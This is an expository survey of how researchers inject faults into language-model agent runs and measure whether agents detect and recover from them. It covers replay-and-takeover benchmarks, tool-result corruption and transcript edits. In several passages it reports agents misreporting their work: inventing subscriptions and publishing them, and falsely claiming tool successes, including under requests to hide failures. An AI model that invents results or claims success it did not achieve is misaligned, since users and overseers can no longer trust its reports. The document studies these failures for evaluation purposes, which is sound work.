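# Injecting faults into language-model agent runs: methods, timing, severity and repeatability

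## What a fault injection is and where it can enter an agent's run

Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault into a working system to observe how the system responds. Engineers have used it on hardware and software for decades. Researchers now use it on language-model agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task by choosing one action after another, such as searching a database, editing a file, clicking a button or sending a message.

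Most agent benchmarks measure whether the agent reaches its goal while everything around it works. Real services time out, have their fields renamed by their operators, and sometimes return old values from a cache. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) adds that a benchmark that scores only the final result gives the same mark to an agent that never noticed a fault and an agent that noticed it but found no way around it. An experimenter who injects the fault knows what went wrong and at which step, and can check the agent's reaction at that step separately from the final result.

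### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user gives an instruction. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, its tools and its environment, combines the instruction with standing rules and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests an action, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message and requests no further action. A single instruction can take hundreds of rounds.

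In an experiment, the harness also records and scores the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the test around it.

Codex resends the whole conversation at every round, so the model's only record of the run is the text in the current prompt. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. An experimenter can therefore change the model's record of earlier events by editing either the conversation or the shorter list.

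### Transcript and world state

The transcript consists of the messages, actions and tool results in the model's input when it generates its next step. (Anthropic uses "transcript" more broadly, for the complete record of a run.) The world state is what the files, databases and applications actually contain, whether or not the agent has inspected them.

A tool call returns text, which goes into the transcript, and may also change something outside the transcript, such as a row in a database. The transcript may then not match the state outside it. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

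The world state may also have changed without the transcript showing it. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, considers an agent that updates a support ticket and never receives the response. If the agent tries again, it may apply the update twice. If it assumes success, it may miss that the update never happened. Xu therefore recorded what happened to the tickets in a database independent of the log kept by the agent's own software. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly argues that a transcript showing two payment requests is usually not enough to tell whether the payment service paid twice. Finding out what an agent did therefore requires reading the world state directly.

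### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a computing system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an *error* as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* as the judged or supposed cause of an error.

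An error does not always lead to a failure, because the system may overwrite the bad value or never use it. One component's failure is also a fault for any component that depends on it, so the right term depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose an airline's flight search returns a wrong date. This is a failure of the search service and an external fault for the agent that called it. The wrong date in the agent's transcript is an error. The agent fails too if it books a ticket based on that date, but not if it rechecks the date and corrects it first.

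In a fault-injection experiment, the experimenter starts this chain and observes how far it runs. An *injected fault* is a change the experimenter deliberately makes to the transcript, a tool result, the world state or the interface during a run.

The method comes from an older engineering tradition. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys the deliberate insertion of software faults to anticipate the worst that faulty software can do. Netflix applied the idea to its live service with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down random virtual machines during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the practice into an experimental method. The engineer picks a measurable sign of normal operation, which at Netflix was the number of video streams that users start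 each second, then injects a failure for one group of users and compares them with a control group. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies chaos engineering to language-model agents. Kraishan observes that agents give the experimenter more to measure than conventional software does. Besides whether an agent recovers, the experimenter can check whether it noticed the fault, because an agent also writes about its situation.

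### Clean runs, triggered faults and silent faults

For an agent, the counterpart of the control group is the *clean run*, in which the agent does the same task with no fault injected. One clean run is a weak comparison because models do not behave identically each time. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so an agent that ends in an unexpected state after a fault might have done so without it. The injecting software could also disturb a run. To guard against this, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, send their clean runs through the same software, which passes every message on unchanged.

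The *injection point* is the step, call or event at which the fault enters the run. In Kraishan's experiment, the fault was set to enter at the first eligible call at or after step ⌊*T*/2⌋, where *T* is the number of user turns in the task and the brackets mean rounding down. A planned fault may not take effect, for example because the agent never calls the affected tool. A run is *triggered* when the planned fault took effect and reached the agent. Timeouts took effect in 99% of the trials that scheduled them, but the removal of one tool did so in only 71%. Kraishan excluded the untriggered trials from the analysis, which reduced the number of trials from 1,920 to 1,694.

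Counting runs in which the fault never occurred would credit agents with surviving it. In tests where the harness is meant to kill a running process, Jarmak likewise treats a trial as invalid, not as a pass, unless the process's exit status confirms the kill.

A *loud fault* shows the agent an explicit error, such as a timeout message or a notice that a tool is unavailable. A *silent fault* leaves the output well formed and plausible but wrong. Kraishan, who calls silent faults "quiet", produced them by shifting a returned number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field, while keeping the result's type and shape. Agents reacted to the loud faults far more often than to the silent ones.

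Authors use the word "silent" for different things. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses "silent API failure" for a tool response that has a success code but contains a wrong number, and "silent fault" for its cause. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses "silent failure" for an agent confidently answering with invented content after a tool has failed, though the tool may have clearly reported its own failure. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a silent failure means that the system delivers no output. Their nearest match to a silent fault is an "unsignaled" failure in the component that the agent relies on.

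A *disturbance* is a deliberate change that makes nothing false or broken, such as a new instruction from the user halfway through a run. It tests whether the agent can adapt.

### One task, five interventions

In this invented example, a passenger asks an airline's support agent to move a return flight from Friday 12 March to Sunday 14 March and to confirm the change. The agent can look up a booking, search for flights, change a booking and send a confirmation. In a run with no faults, it looks up the booking, searches for Sunday flights, finds flight 418, moves the passenger to it, reads the booking back and sends the confirmation. At the end, the transcript matches the airline's database.

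An experimenter could interfere with this run in at least five ways.

**A wrong change in the history.** Before the agent takes its next step, the experimenter gives it a transcript in which it has already moved the wrong flight, the outbound one. The agent has to notice a mistake that looks like its own. If the experimenter changes only the transcript, the database still holds the correct outbound flight, and a fresh lookup will contradict the transcript. If the experimenter also makes the change in the database, the lookup will match the transcript, and the agent will need to undo the change.

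A fault can put a false date in a lookup result. Flight 422 leaves on Monday, but when the agent searches for Sunday flights, the harness alters the result to show flight 422 with Sunday's date. The airline's records stay correct. If the fault lasts for only one call, a second search would expose the false date. If it lasts for the rest of the run, the agent needs another source, such as the updated booking record. This fault is silent, whereas a timeout on the same search would be a loud one.

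**A record changed without the agent's knowledge.** The agent moves the booking to Sunday and receives a message that the change succeeded. Before it sends the confirmation, the experimenter sets the stored booking back to Friday, as a colleague or an overnight job might do in real life. Everything in the transcript was true when it was recorded, but the success message is now out of date. The agent can find this out only by reading the booking again. This complicates the rule about untriggered runs, because an agent that never rereads the record never encounters the change, and an experimenter who discards all such runs may be discarding those in which the agent was careless.

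In this version, the agent uses the airline's website, working from screenshots. The latest screenshot shows the button for the Sunday flight at the top of the list. Before the agent's click arrives, the page inserts another flight above it, so the same spot on the screen now selects Monday. The stored booking is still correct until the agent's own click damages it.

**A user who changes the request.** After the agent has found flight 418, the passenger writes that Monday would be better. This is a disturbance, since the earlier search results are still accurate. The correct final booking has changed, so the scoring has to change too, because an agent that completes the original request has done the wrong thing.

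| Intervention | What it alters | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong change in the history | The transcript: an action that looks like the agent's own | The stored booking (unless the experimenter also executes the change), the tools and the request |
| A false date from a lookup | The tool result: one returned value | The airline's records, the earlier transcript and the request |
| A record altered behind the agent | The world state: the stored booking | The transcript, including a success message that is now out of date; the tools, which return the new record accurately |
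| A page that changes before the click | The interface: what a click at a given spot will do | The stored booking, until the agent clicks; the request |
| A user who changes the request | The goal: which final booking is correct | The airline's records, the tools and the accuracy of the earlier results |

The table describes the moment of injection, but the effects then spread. The false date enters the transcript when the harness appends the search result, and it enters the database if the agent books flight 422. A corrupted lookup and a shifted button can lead to the same wrong booking, so you cannot identify the fault from the final state alone. Where the injecting code sits is separate from what it alters. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, offers hooks at model calls, tool calls and messages between agents.

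### Related experiments with a different object

Four related lines of research use similar techniques to study something else. Researchers studying prompt injection hide malicious instructions in content the agent reads, so the intervention is an attack by an adversary. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) separates such threats from operational faults like late responses and content errors. Researchers studying hardware faults damage the model itself. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues flip two bits in a single model weight and leave the tools and the environment free of faults. Zhou and colleagues corrupt, delay or drop the messages that cooperating agents send one another, but don't tamper with any agent's reasoning or tools. Finally, some benchmarks give the agent the task of repairing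 the fault. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) injects faults into a cluster of machines and scores how the agent handles the incident, whereas the agent in the flight example has a different task and isn't warned that anything is wrong.

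## Replaying a run up to a wrong action and handing over control

Agents make mistakes on their own, but at different steps in different runs, and two agents rarely make the same mistake in the same situation. This makes their recoveries hard to compare. One solution is to take a recorded run that contains a wrong action, re-execute its actions from the saved starting state through the wrong one (*replay*), and then let the agent under test continue (*takeover*). Replay carries out the wrong action in the rebuilt environment, so the mistake is in both the transcript and the environment's state, and the two agree.

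In this version of the flight example, the outbound flight has moved in the airline's database as well as in the transcript. A fresh lookup would not expose the mistake, so the agent has to find it by comparing the booking with the passenger's request, which was about the return flight.

### From a failed run to a takeover

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer by reading screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. The procedure has seven steps.

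1. Collect failed runs. Bu and colleagues gathered about 1,500, from 12 agents working on the desktop tasks of an existing benchmark, OSWorld.
2. Find the root cause. Human experts located the action that ruined each run and assigned it one or more of 11 error types.
3. Repair unrelated slips. The experts corrected any other mistakes before the root cause, so that the history contains only one.
4. Restore a snapshot of the machine as it was at the start of the task.
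5. Replay the corrected early steps, then the root-cause action, then the next *d* steps of the failed run.
6. Convert the history. Agents write their actions in different formats, so the harness stores each step as a short summary plus executable mouse and keyboard code, and translates it into the format of the agent under test.
7. Hand over. The agent receives the task, the converted history and the live machine, and carries on.

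The number *d* is the *takeover depth*. At depth 0 the agent takes over right after the wrong action, and at depth 5 it takes over after the failed run has taken five more steps.

All the later steps depend on step 2, and researchers define the root cause differently. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task was still solvable. Opening the wrong menu and closing it again therefore doesn't count. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on mobile phones, instead uses the first action that fails to advance the task, and keeps only errors that an agent could recover from. Even a harmless, pointless click counts under this definition, so the state right after the error can be damaged in one benchmark and nearly intact in another.

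A wrong label has a similar effect, because the agent may then take over a run in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Lim and colleagues used a language model to label 312 of their 392 cases. When they checked this method against human labels, 90.8% of the steps it flagged were right, so roughly one takeover in eleven would start at the wrong step. Hu and colleagues used ten graduate students as annotators and report high agreement between them on whether a run completed its task, but not how often two annotators would pick the same root-cause step.

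Step 3 isolates one mistake, but it also produces a history that no agent generated and that is tidier than the runs in which such mistakes normally occur. Step 5 can fail because the same actions do not always rebuild the same state. Bu and colleagues had annotators confirm each replay. In 15 of their 80 human-labelled cases, Lim and colleagues restored a saved snapshot instead of replaying the actions.

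### Success falls as the takeover gets deeper

GUI-RobustEval has 1,216 test cases at depths 0, 1, 3 and 5. Bu and colleagues ran each agent three times and counted a case as a success if the agent went on to complete the original task. Four of their agents show the pattern:

| Success rate (%) at takeover depth | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
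| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |

Every agent tested lost between a third and three quarters of its depth-0 success by depth 5. The size of the drop from depth 0 to depth 1 is hard to interpret because the paper describes depth 0 in two ways. In the construction procedure, the harness has already replayed the root-cause action at depth 0, but the experimental setup describes depth 0 as the "verified-correct prefix only". If the second description is right, the drop includes the effect of the error itself.

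Bu and colleagues also recorded whether the agent recognised the error in its first thought after takeover. GPT 5.1 alone did so in 33.9% of cases. When GPT 5.1 planned and the smaller Jedi-7B located targets on the screen, the rate was 34.6%, yet the pair completed more than twice as many tasks at every depth. A low success rate after takeover can therefore come from inaccurate clicking as well as from failure to notice the mistake.

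Hu and colleagues extended the method to much greater depths in a benchmark called OS-RecoveryEval. Its 184 tasks take about 60 steps on average and often span several applications. Six agents attempted each task three times from a clean start. If an agent failed all three times, the researchers kept the best of its failed runs, which gave 619 failures. They replayed each one to depths 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, skipping a depth if the run was too short or the error had become explicit by then. This produced 2,250 takeover states.

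The agents kept only the 20 most recent screenshots in their input. The screenshot from the root-cause step is still in the input at depths up to 15 and has been dropped by depth 25, with depth 20 as the boundary. Each agent took over from its own failed runs and had one attempt at each state.

| Takeover depth | Recovered, all six agents | Recovered, three strongest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 of 619 (7.8%) | 32 of 137 (23.4%) |
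| 5 | 24 of 483 (5.0%) | 17 of 86 (19.8%) |
| 10 | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 11 of 66 (16.7%) |
| 15 | 9 of 320 (2.8%) | 6 of 45 (13.3%) |
| 20 | 5 of 247 (2.0%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| 25 | 0 of 180 (0%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |

The three strongest agents were GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. Hu and colleagues describe the last row as a collapse and name the lost screenshot as a key cause, but the counts are too small to support much of that. These three agents had only 19 states at depth 25 (GPT 5.5 had two), and at their depth-20 rate they would have recovered in about two of them. If the five recoveries that all six agents made at depth 20 had fallen at random among the 427 states at depths 20 and 25, all five would have landed at depth 20 about one time in sixteen. The states at each depth also differ, because only 180 of the 619 failures reach depth 25, and they are the ones in which the error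 stayed hidden longest.

### What depth mixes together

Even with larger samples, a fall in success with depth would have at least three possible causes. A failed run from Hu and colleagues shows all of them. The user had asked the agent to collect every recurring charge from a bank account, write a memo listing the most expensive ones, and post an update about them on a professional network. At step 4 the bank's page listed seven automatic payments, but the agent opened none of them. The root cause of the failure came at step 14, when the agent left the bank's site on the mistaken assumption that it had the information it needed. It wrote four invented subscriptions into the memo at step 32, saved the memo at step 54, and published the list at step 64.

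The first cause is damage that builds up before the handover. An agent that takes over at step 14 only has to go back to the bank's site. One that takes over at step 34 has to correct a false memo, and one that takes over at step 64 has to correct a public post as well.

The history also grows more misleading with each step, because the agent adds text that treats the charges as settled, and a model that generates its next action from that text is likely to continue in the same way. Bu and colleagues suggest that damage and misleading history probably explain the decline in their own benchmark. Hu and colleagues note that the root-cause screenshot is still in view at depths of five or less.

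At greater depths, the agent can no longer see the useful evidence, which in this run was the list of seven payments at step 4. With a window of 20 screenshots, that list is gone by depth 10, well before the root-cause screenshot drops out. A cut-off based on the root-cause step can therefore misplace when the agent loses what it needs.

Separating these causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Rerunning the depth-25 states with a window of 40 screenshots would restore the evidence without reducing the damage. Giving the agent the damaged machine with a shortened history would remove the misleading text without repairing the damage. Hu and colleagues kept the window at 20 throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much each of the three causes contributed to the decline.

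Each state was the starting point for three runs, which differed in how much the agent was told about the error. In the first, the agent had no hint. In the second, a notice said that an earlier step contained an error. In the third, the notice also gave the step, the application and the type of error. Recoveries rose from 102 to 145 to 226 out of 2,250. For the three strongest agents together, the rate rose from 18.0% to 24.3% to 36.8%. Since all three runs started from the same state, the differences show how many recoveries the agents missed because they did not know that there was an error, or did not know where it was.

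Agents also had trouble repairing errors they had been helped to locate. In 1,539 of the states, the error had spread to at least one other application. Agents returned to the application where it began in 33% of these runs without a hint and in 93% when told the error's location. Under all three conditions, only about one in ten of the runs that returned there ended in recovery. Some of the others may have failed because the agent couldn't do the task even without the earlier error, since it had failed each of these tasks three times from a clean start.

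### Whose history the agent inherits

An agent that takes over its own failed run reads text in its own style and format, but different agents then face different errors. GPT 5.5 contributed 27 failures to OS-RecoveryEval and OpenCUA-72B contributed 166, and a strong agent's few failures tend to be on the hardest tasks. GPT 5.5's overall recovery rate of 21.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's of 23.7% come from different sets of states, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the two agents.

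GUI-RobustEval gives every agent the same cases, so all agents face the same errors. But most of the cases come from other models, so an agent usually has to continue a history that it would not have written, translated from another format. Bu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that comparisons between depths for a single agent remain valid, because the conversion is the same at every depth. This argument doesn't apply to comparisons between agents, since the translated history may suit one agent's format better than another's.

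Lim and colleagues control for this by handing over the same run just before and just after the first error, and by also running the task from the beginning. On their 312 machine-labelled cases, the phone agent GUI-Owl-7B succeeded 56.7% of the time from a clean start, 40.4% when it took over before the error and 27.2% when it took over after it. More than half of the total drop was already present when the agent took over before the error. An experimenter who compared only the clean start with the takeover after the error would have blamed the error for the whole drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.5%, 62.2% and 58.3% in the same three conditions, so the effect of inheriting another agent's work varies a great deal between models.

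The drop before the error may not come entirely from inheriting another agent's history, because that agent may also have left the phone in a state that is hard to continue from. But the comparison between the two takeover points holds nearly everything fixed except the one wrong action, and any takeover experiment could include it with little extra work. Inheriting another agent's history is also realistic in some settings. Lim and colleagues mention systems that start a task with a small, cheap model and switch to a stronger one when the small model gets stuck.

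### Driving a successful run off course

In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), Bang, Park and colleagues introduce ReTRACE, a framework that tests whether an agent can return a computer to an earlier, intact state. The agent under test first completes a task. The harness then replays its actions three times from the start, and the researchers keep the run only if every replay succeeds. They choose the state at a step in the middle of the run as the target. The harness replays the run up to that step, and then a second copy of the model, the *perturbing policy*, takes over with instructions to drive the run off course. It usually gets one step in the short version of the test and five in the long one. The researchers keep the result if the benchmark's own checker confirms that the task now fails. The agent under test then has up to 1, 3 or 10 steps to restore the target state.

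The difficulty lies in deciding whether it has. A computer's state has a visible part, the screen, and a hidden part, such as the contents of configuration files. Two states can look identical and behave differently. Bang and colleagues therefore define *transition-consistent recovery* by behaviour. Write *T*(*s*, *a*) for the state that action *a* produces from state *s*. Suppose the original run passed through the target state *s*ₖ, took action *a*ₖ and arrived at *s*ₖ₊₁. A recovered state *ŝ* is transition-consistent if

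*T*(*ŝ*, *a*ₖ) = *s*ₖ₊₁,

that is, if the original next action leads to the original next state. Checking whole states at every step is impractical, so in practice the harness replays all the remaining original actions from *ŝ* and runs the benchmark's checker at the end. If the task succeeds, the recovery passes. As a second condition, the screenshot of the recovered state has to match the target's almost exactly.

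Suppose the task is to type a heading into a document and save it in the Documents folder. In the successful run, the agent opens the program, types the heading, presses the save shortcut and confirms. The target state is the one just after the heading is typed. The perturbing policy opens the preferences window and changes the default folder to Downloads. The agent under test closes the window without changing the folder back, and the screen now matches the target. A test based on screenshots alone would pass it. But when the harness replays the save and the confirmation, the file goes to Downloads, the checker finds nothing in Documents, and the recovery fails. If the agent had changed the folder back first, the same two actions would have saved the file in Documents.

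The replay tests only the parts of the hidden state that the rest of this particular run uses. If the perturbing policy had changed how often the program makes automatic backups, the agent would pass without restoring that setting, because none of the remaining actions depends on it and the checker does not inspect it. The replay can also be too strict. If the agent reopens the document in a slightly different position, a replayed click at fixed coordinates may miss its button, even though a person would consider the document restored.

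Bang and colleagues checked the criterion by asking 12 people to judge whether recovered states matched their targets. The full test agreed with the human judgement more often than a version without the screenshot condition in 82% of comparisons, and more often than a version without the replay in 63%. It agreed more often than GPT-5.4 acting as a judge in 54%, which is close to even. The evidence for combining the two conditions is therefore stronger than the evidence for preferring replay to a good model judge.

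The framework also counts an agent as having recovered only if it restores the earlier state, which is narrower than the usual meaning of recovery. When the agents carried on from the damaged state, they seldom did this. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time on average. When Bang and colleagues told the agents to return to that earlier state and showed them what it looked like, the rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. They conclude that the ability is latent. But an agent that is only trying to finish its task has no reason to go back if it can reach the goal by another route, and the framework counts that as a failure to recover.

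The filtering also leaves each agent with a different set of test tasks, because it keeps only those the agent completes repeatably. About 70% of the candidate starting points survived the three replays for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld, compared with 18% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

### Swapping one argument in the agent's own call

The smallest intervention of this kind changes a single value. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, let the agent write its first tool call, intercepted it before execution and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one. The replacement could change a weather request from London to Manchester, move a date by 180 days, or swap one patient's identifier for another's. The tool then ran the altered call, and the agent received the result.

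Because the change comes after the agent has written the call, the agent can't refuse it. It can only notice that the result doesn't fit and call the tool again. The experimenter has to decide which version of the call the transcript will show. If it shows Manchester, the agent appears to have made a mistake. If it shows London followed by Manchester's weather, the tool appears to be at fault, and the experiment comes closer to corrupting a tool result. Gurram's logs keep both the argument the agent wrote and the one the tool executed, so anyone reading them can check later whose error it was.

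Gurram paired each injected run with a clean run by the same model and measured the effect as the difference in error rates, P(wrong | injected) − P(wrong | clean). Across 1,085 pairs from seven older models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). In 286 pairs only the injected run was wrong, and in 47 only the clean run was.

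In some of the injected runs the swap never took effect. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 injected runs, because it tended to write its call and its final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without executing the call. Its error rate was about 95% with or without the injection, so the measured effect was close to zero. An earlier version of the study said this model had "rejected" 95% of the injections. Gurram has since replaced that analysis and withdrawn several claims based on it. In 376 pairs, the harness executed one or more of the injected run's calls and rejected none of them as invalid. Among these pairs, the increase was 44.7 points. That figure is closer to the effect of a fault that reaches the agent, but it describes a selected group, because the agent's behavior in the injected run determined which pairs were included.

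The measured effect depended heavily on how the answers were scored. Gurram's main measure compares the executed calls and the values in the answer with the correct ones, which can be recomputed because the tools are simulated. When three language models judged the same answers against short descriptions of the task, the effect shrank to 2.5 points. With a simple text match it became −3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference.

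### Errors that people write and errors that agents make

The wrong actions in GUI-RobustEval, OS-RecoveryEval and AndroidFlux are mistakes that agents made while trying to do the task. Gurram's swaps were written deliberately. ReTRACE is in between, since the researchers pick the step and tell a model to act wrongly there, but the model chooses the wrong action.

The usual objection to authored errors is that they are unlike real ones, and there is good evidence for this. Bu and colleagues compared the failed runs of their 12 agents with three existing training sets of errors that people made or researchers constructed. The training sets contained mostly low-level slips that are visible at once, whereas the agents' own failures more often involved bad plans or misread progress and took several steps to become visible. This difference affects recovery scores. In GUI-RobustEval, agents completed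 the task 43.1% of the time after clicking the wrong element, but only 12.7% of the time after working on the wrong file or range of cells. In OS-RecoveryEval, execution slips caused 19.1% of the failures but accounted for 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries at depth 0, and no agent recovered unaided from a planning error. A benchmark of hand-written misclicks would therefore make agents look much better at recovery than they are.

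Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) add in *SecondChance* that injected errors tend to return a failure message, while an agent's own errors usually return a success message. That is a fair criticism of many benchmarks, but it doesn't apply to all authored errors. Gurram's altered calls, for example, ran normally and returned plausible results.

Experimenters who use harvested errors give up control over the type and position of those errors. GUI-RobustEval labels 105 of its source runs as failures to click accurately and only 13 as failures to stop when the task was done. Experimenters also can't place the same planning error at both step 5 and step 40 of the same task. Type and position are correlated too, because a failure to stop can happen only once the task is finished or has proved impossible. A difference between early and late errors may therefore be due to the type of error.

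Harvested errors also lack a natural baseline. OS-RecoveryEval contains only tasks that the agent failed three times out of three, so there is no clean run in which the same agent succeeds. Gurram, by contrast, had 516 pairs in which the clean run was correct, and 286 of them (55.4%) went wrong after the swap. ReTRACE also has a baseline, because every test begins with a run that the agent completed.

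Harvested errors are the better sample for estimating how often agents recover from the mistakes they actually make. The experimenter has to place errors by hand to find out whether an early error does more harm than a late one, or a wrong date more than a wrong name. The two methods can be combined by taking a kind of error that is common in harvested runs, such as editing the wrong file, and executing an example of it at a chosen step of a successful run. The successful run then serves as the baseline. However, someone still has to write the wrong action and the reasoning behind it, and the agent may treat that text differently from its own.

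## Writing wrong actions or reasoning into the transcript alone

Replay requires a saved starting state, a working environment and the time to re-execute every action. A cheaper method is to write the mistake into the transcript and execute nothing, so that the agent continues from an event that never happened. Such a *text-only edit* can take four forms, shown here with the flight-change task:

- **A past tool call with an invented result.** The history contains a search for Sunday flights and an error message in reply, but nobody ran the search.
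- **A complete failure trace.** The history contains several rounds of plans, calls and results with mistakes in them, and the agent has to continue from the end.
- **An altered reasoning step.** The experimenter changes "return flight" to "outbound flight" in the model's own reasoning and lets the model go on from there.
- **A history seeded with small errors.** The agent has already answered 99 questions about fares in the same conversation, and the experimenter makes a chosen share of those recorded answers wrong.

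### When the transcript and the world state disagree

Suppose an experimenter writes into the transcript that the agent deleted a file it should have kept, but doesn't delete the file. When the agent lists the directory, the file is still there. The agent could infer that the deletion failed, that someone restored the file, or that the record is wrong. The last is correct, but the agent has little reason to suspect it, because a working harness records only what it executed.

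When the transcript records a deletion that never happened, there is also nothing to repair. An agent that finds the file and carries on has behaved sensibly, but it hasn't recovered from a deletion, which would have meant finding a backup or telling the user about the loss. An agent that rebuilds the file from memory without looking may overwrite the good copy, although the same action could have been the right repair after a real deletion. The experiment therefore measures how the agent resolves a contradiction that the experimenter created, not how often it recovers from errors. That can still be useful to measure, because records in real services do sometimes stop matching the actual state.

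Text-only edits are sound when nothing the agent can later observe will contradict them. This is true of arithmetic, proofs and unexecuted plans, where the text is the entire state. It is also true when the invented action only reads data. A search for the wrong date doesn't change the airline's database, so an invented search works as well as a real one if its result matches what the tool would have returned. Edits are also sound when the agent's next message ends the run, because the agent has no chance to check the environment. If the history should include a deletion, a payment or a sent message in a live environment, the experimenter should execute that action, as in replay.

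### Fixing the failed observation in advance

The benchmark in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks. Each gives the model a user's request and the record of a failed tool call, and the run ends with the model's reply to the user. A simulator produces the record, and every model receives the same text. The evaluators don't show the model a description of the evidence that a claim of success would need. If a test program has crashed, for example, the model may suggest a next step but must not claim that the tests passed.

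The tasks are divided equally among five kinds of failure: unavailable sources, missing attachments, failed executions, denied permissions and out-of-date data. One fifth of the requests are neutral. The others pressure the model with an expected answer, urgency, a forced choice or a request to conceal the failure.

Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 3,600 responses. The baseline instructions asked only for an accurate and helpful reply. The transparency instruction also prohibited unsupported claims. The "evidence contract" required labelled fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

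| Share of responses (%) | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a success that did not happen | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Invented details that needed missing evidence | 28.3 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Gave a useful response | 74.9 | 89.2 | 98.8 |

The baseline figures depend heavily on the mix of requests. Among the first three models tested, the rate of false success was 28.5% overall, 85.0% for forced choices, and close to zero for neutral requests, urgency and expected answers. Forced choices contributed 17 of the 28.5 points, and requests to conceal the failure contributed nearly all the rest. Each kind of request also came with different tasks, so the figures don't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the task. In a text-only design, the experimenter can easily fix this by attaching all five wordings to the same failed call.

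Every task contains a failure, so a model that always reported failure would never make a false claim of success. Matched tasks in which the tool succeeds would show whether the evidence contract makes models deny real successes. Fixing the observation also prevents retries. A live agent might have called the tool again and succeeded, but allowing retries would have meant that different agents reported on different evidence.

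### Inserting errors into recorded plans

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) used longer histories, in which an agent runs several tool calls in parallel. Each history contains the results of the latest calls and a plan, which is a graph of subtasks with arrows showing which subtasks need the results of others. The agent has to write an analysis of the situation and an updated plan.

The benchmark has 10,626 cases. Guan and colleagues took 2,812 from real runs that contained errors and made the other 7,814 by inserting errors into correct runs. Their 14 error types include a missing dependency between subtasks, a wrong parameter name, an unnecessary call and a timeout. The 4,033 Level 1 cases have the error in the most recent round. The 6,593 Level 2 cases have errors that have spread across rounds, or several errors from different rounds.

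Agents received up to 100 points for the structure of the new plan, the diagnosis and the quality of the repair. A language model judged 13 of the 15 items and gave the same mark as human annotators 81% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, with 69.2 at Level 1 and 66.9 at Level 2. GPT-4o mini averaged 42.0 at Level 1 and 36.9 at Level 2, where it had the lowest average. Guan and colleagues examined two models by error type, and both scored lowest at diagnosing unnecessary calls. GPT-4o mini scored 31.9 for diagnosis on these and 57.9 on missing parameters. An unnecessary call usually produces no error message, so the agent has to notice that the plan didn't need it.

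A language model also simulates the tools, inventing results that fit the plan in its prompt. This avoids the problem of the undeleted file, because no independent record exists to contradict the history, but it leaves no real outcome to check. A run passes if it reaches the last node of the plan within 40 rounds, so the pass rates of 88% to 95% across all models are weak evidence that the tasks were done correctly. The efficiency score is more informative. For a run that passes, it is the number of rounds in the reference solution divided by the number the agent took, capped at 1. One agent blamed an empty result on the wrong subtask and took 18 rounds on a task whose reference solution takes six, so it scored 0.33.

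The prompt asks the agent to assess whether the previous plan was reasonable. Agents in ordinary use aren't asked this, so the diagnosis scores probably overstate how often an agent would notice the error unprompted. The main scores also combine real and inserted errors, so they can't show whether inserted errors are easier to repair.

### Seeding a history with many small errors

Models often become less accurate as a conversation grows, even when each step is simple. This could happen because the prompt is longer or because the model is continuing a pattern of its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these effects by controlling the number of mistakes in the history.

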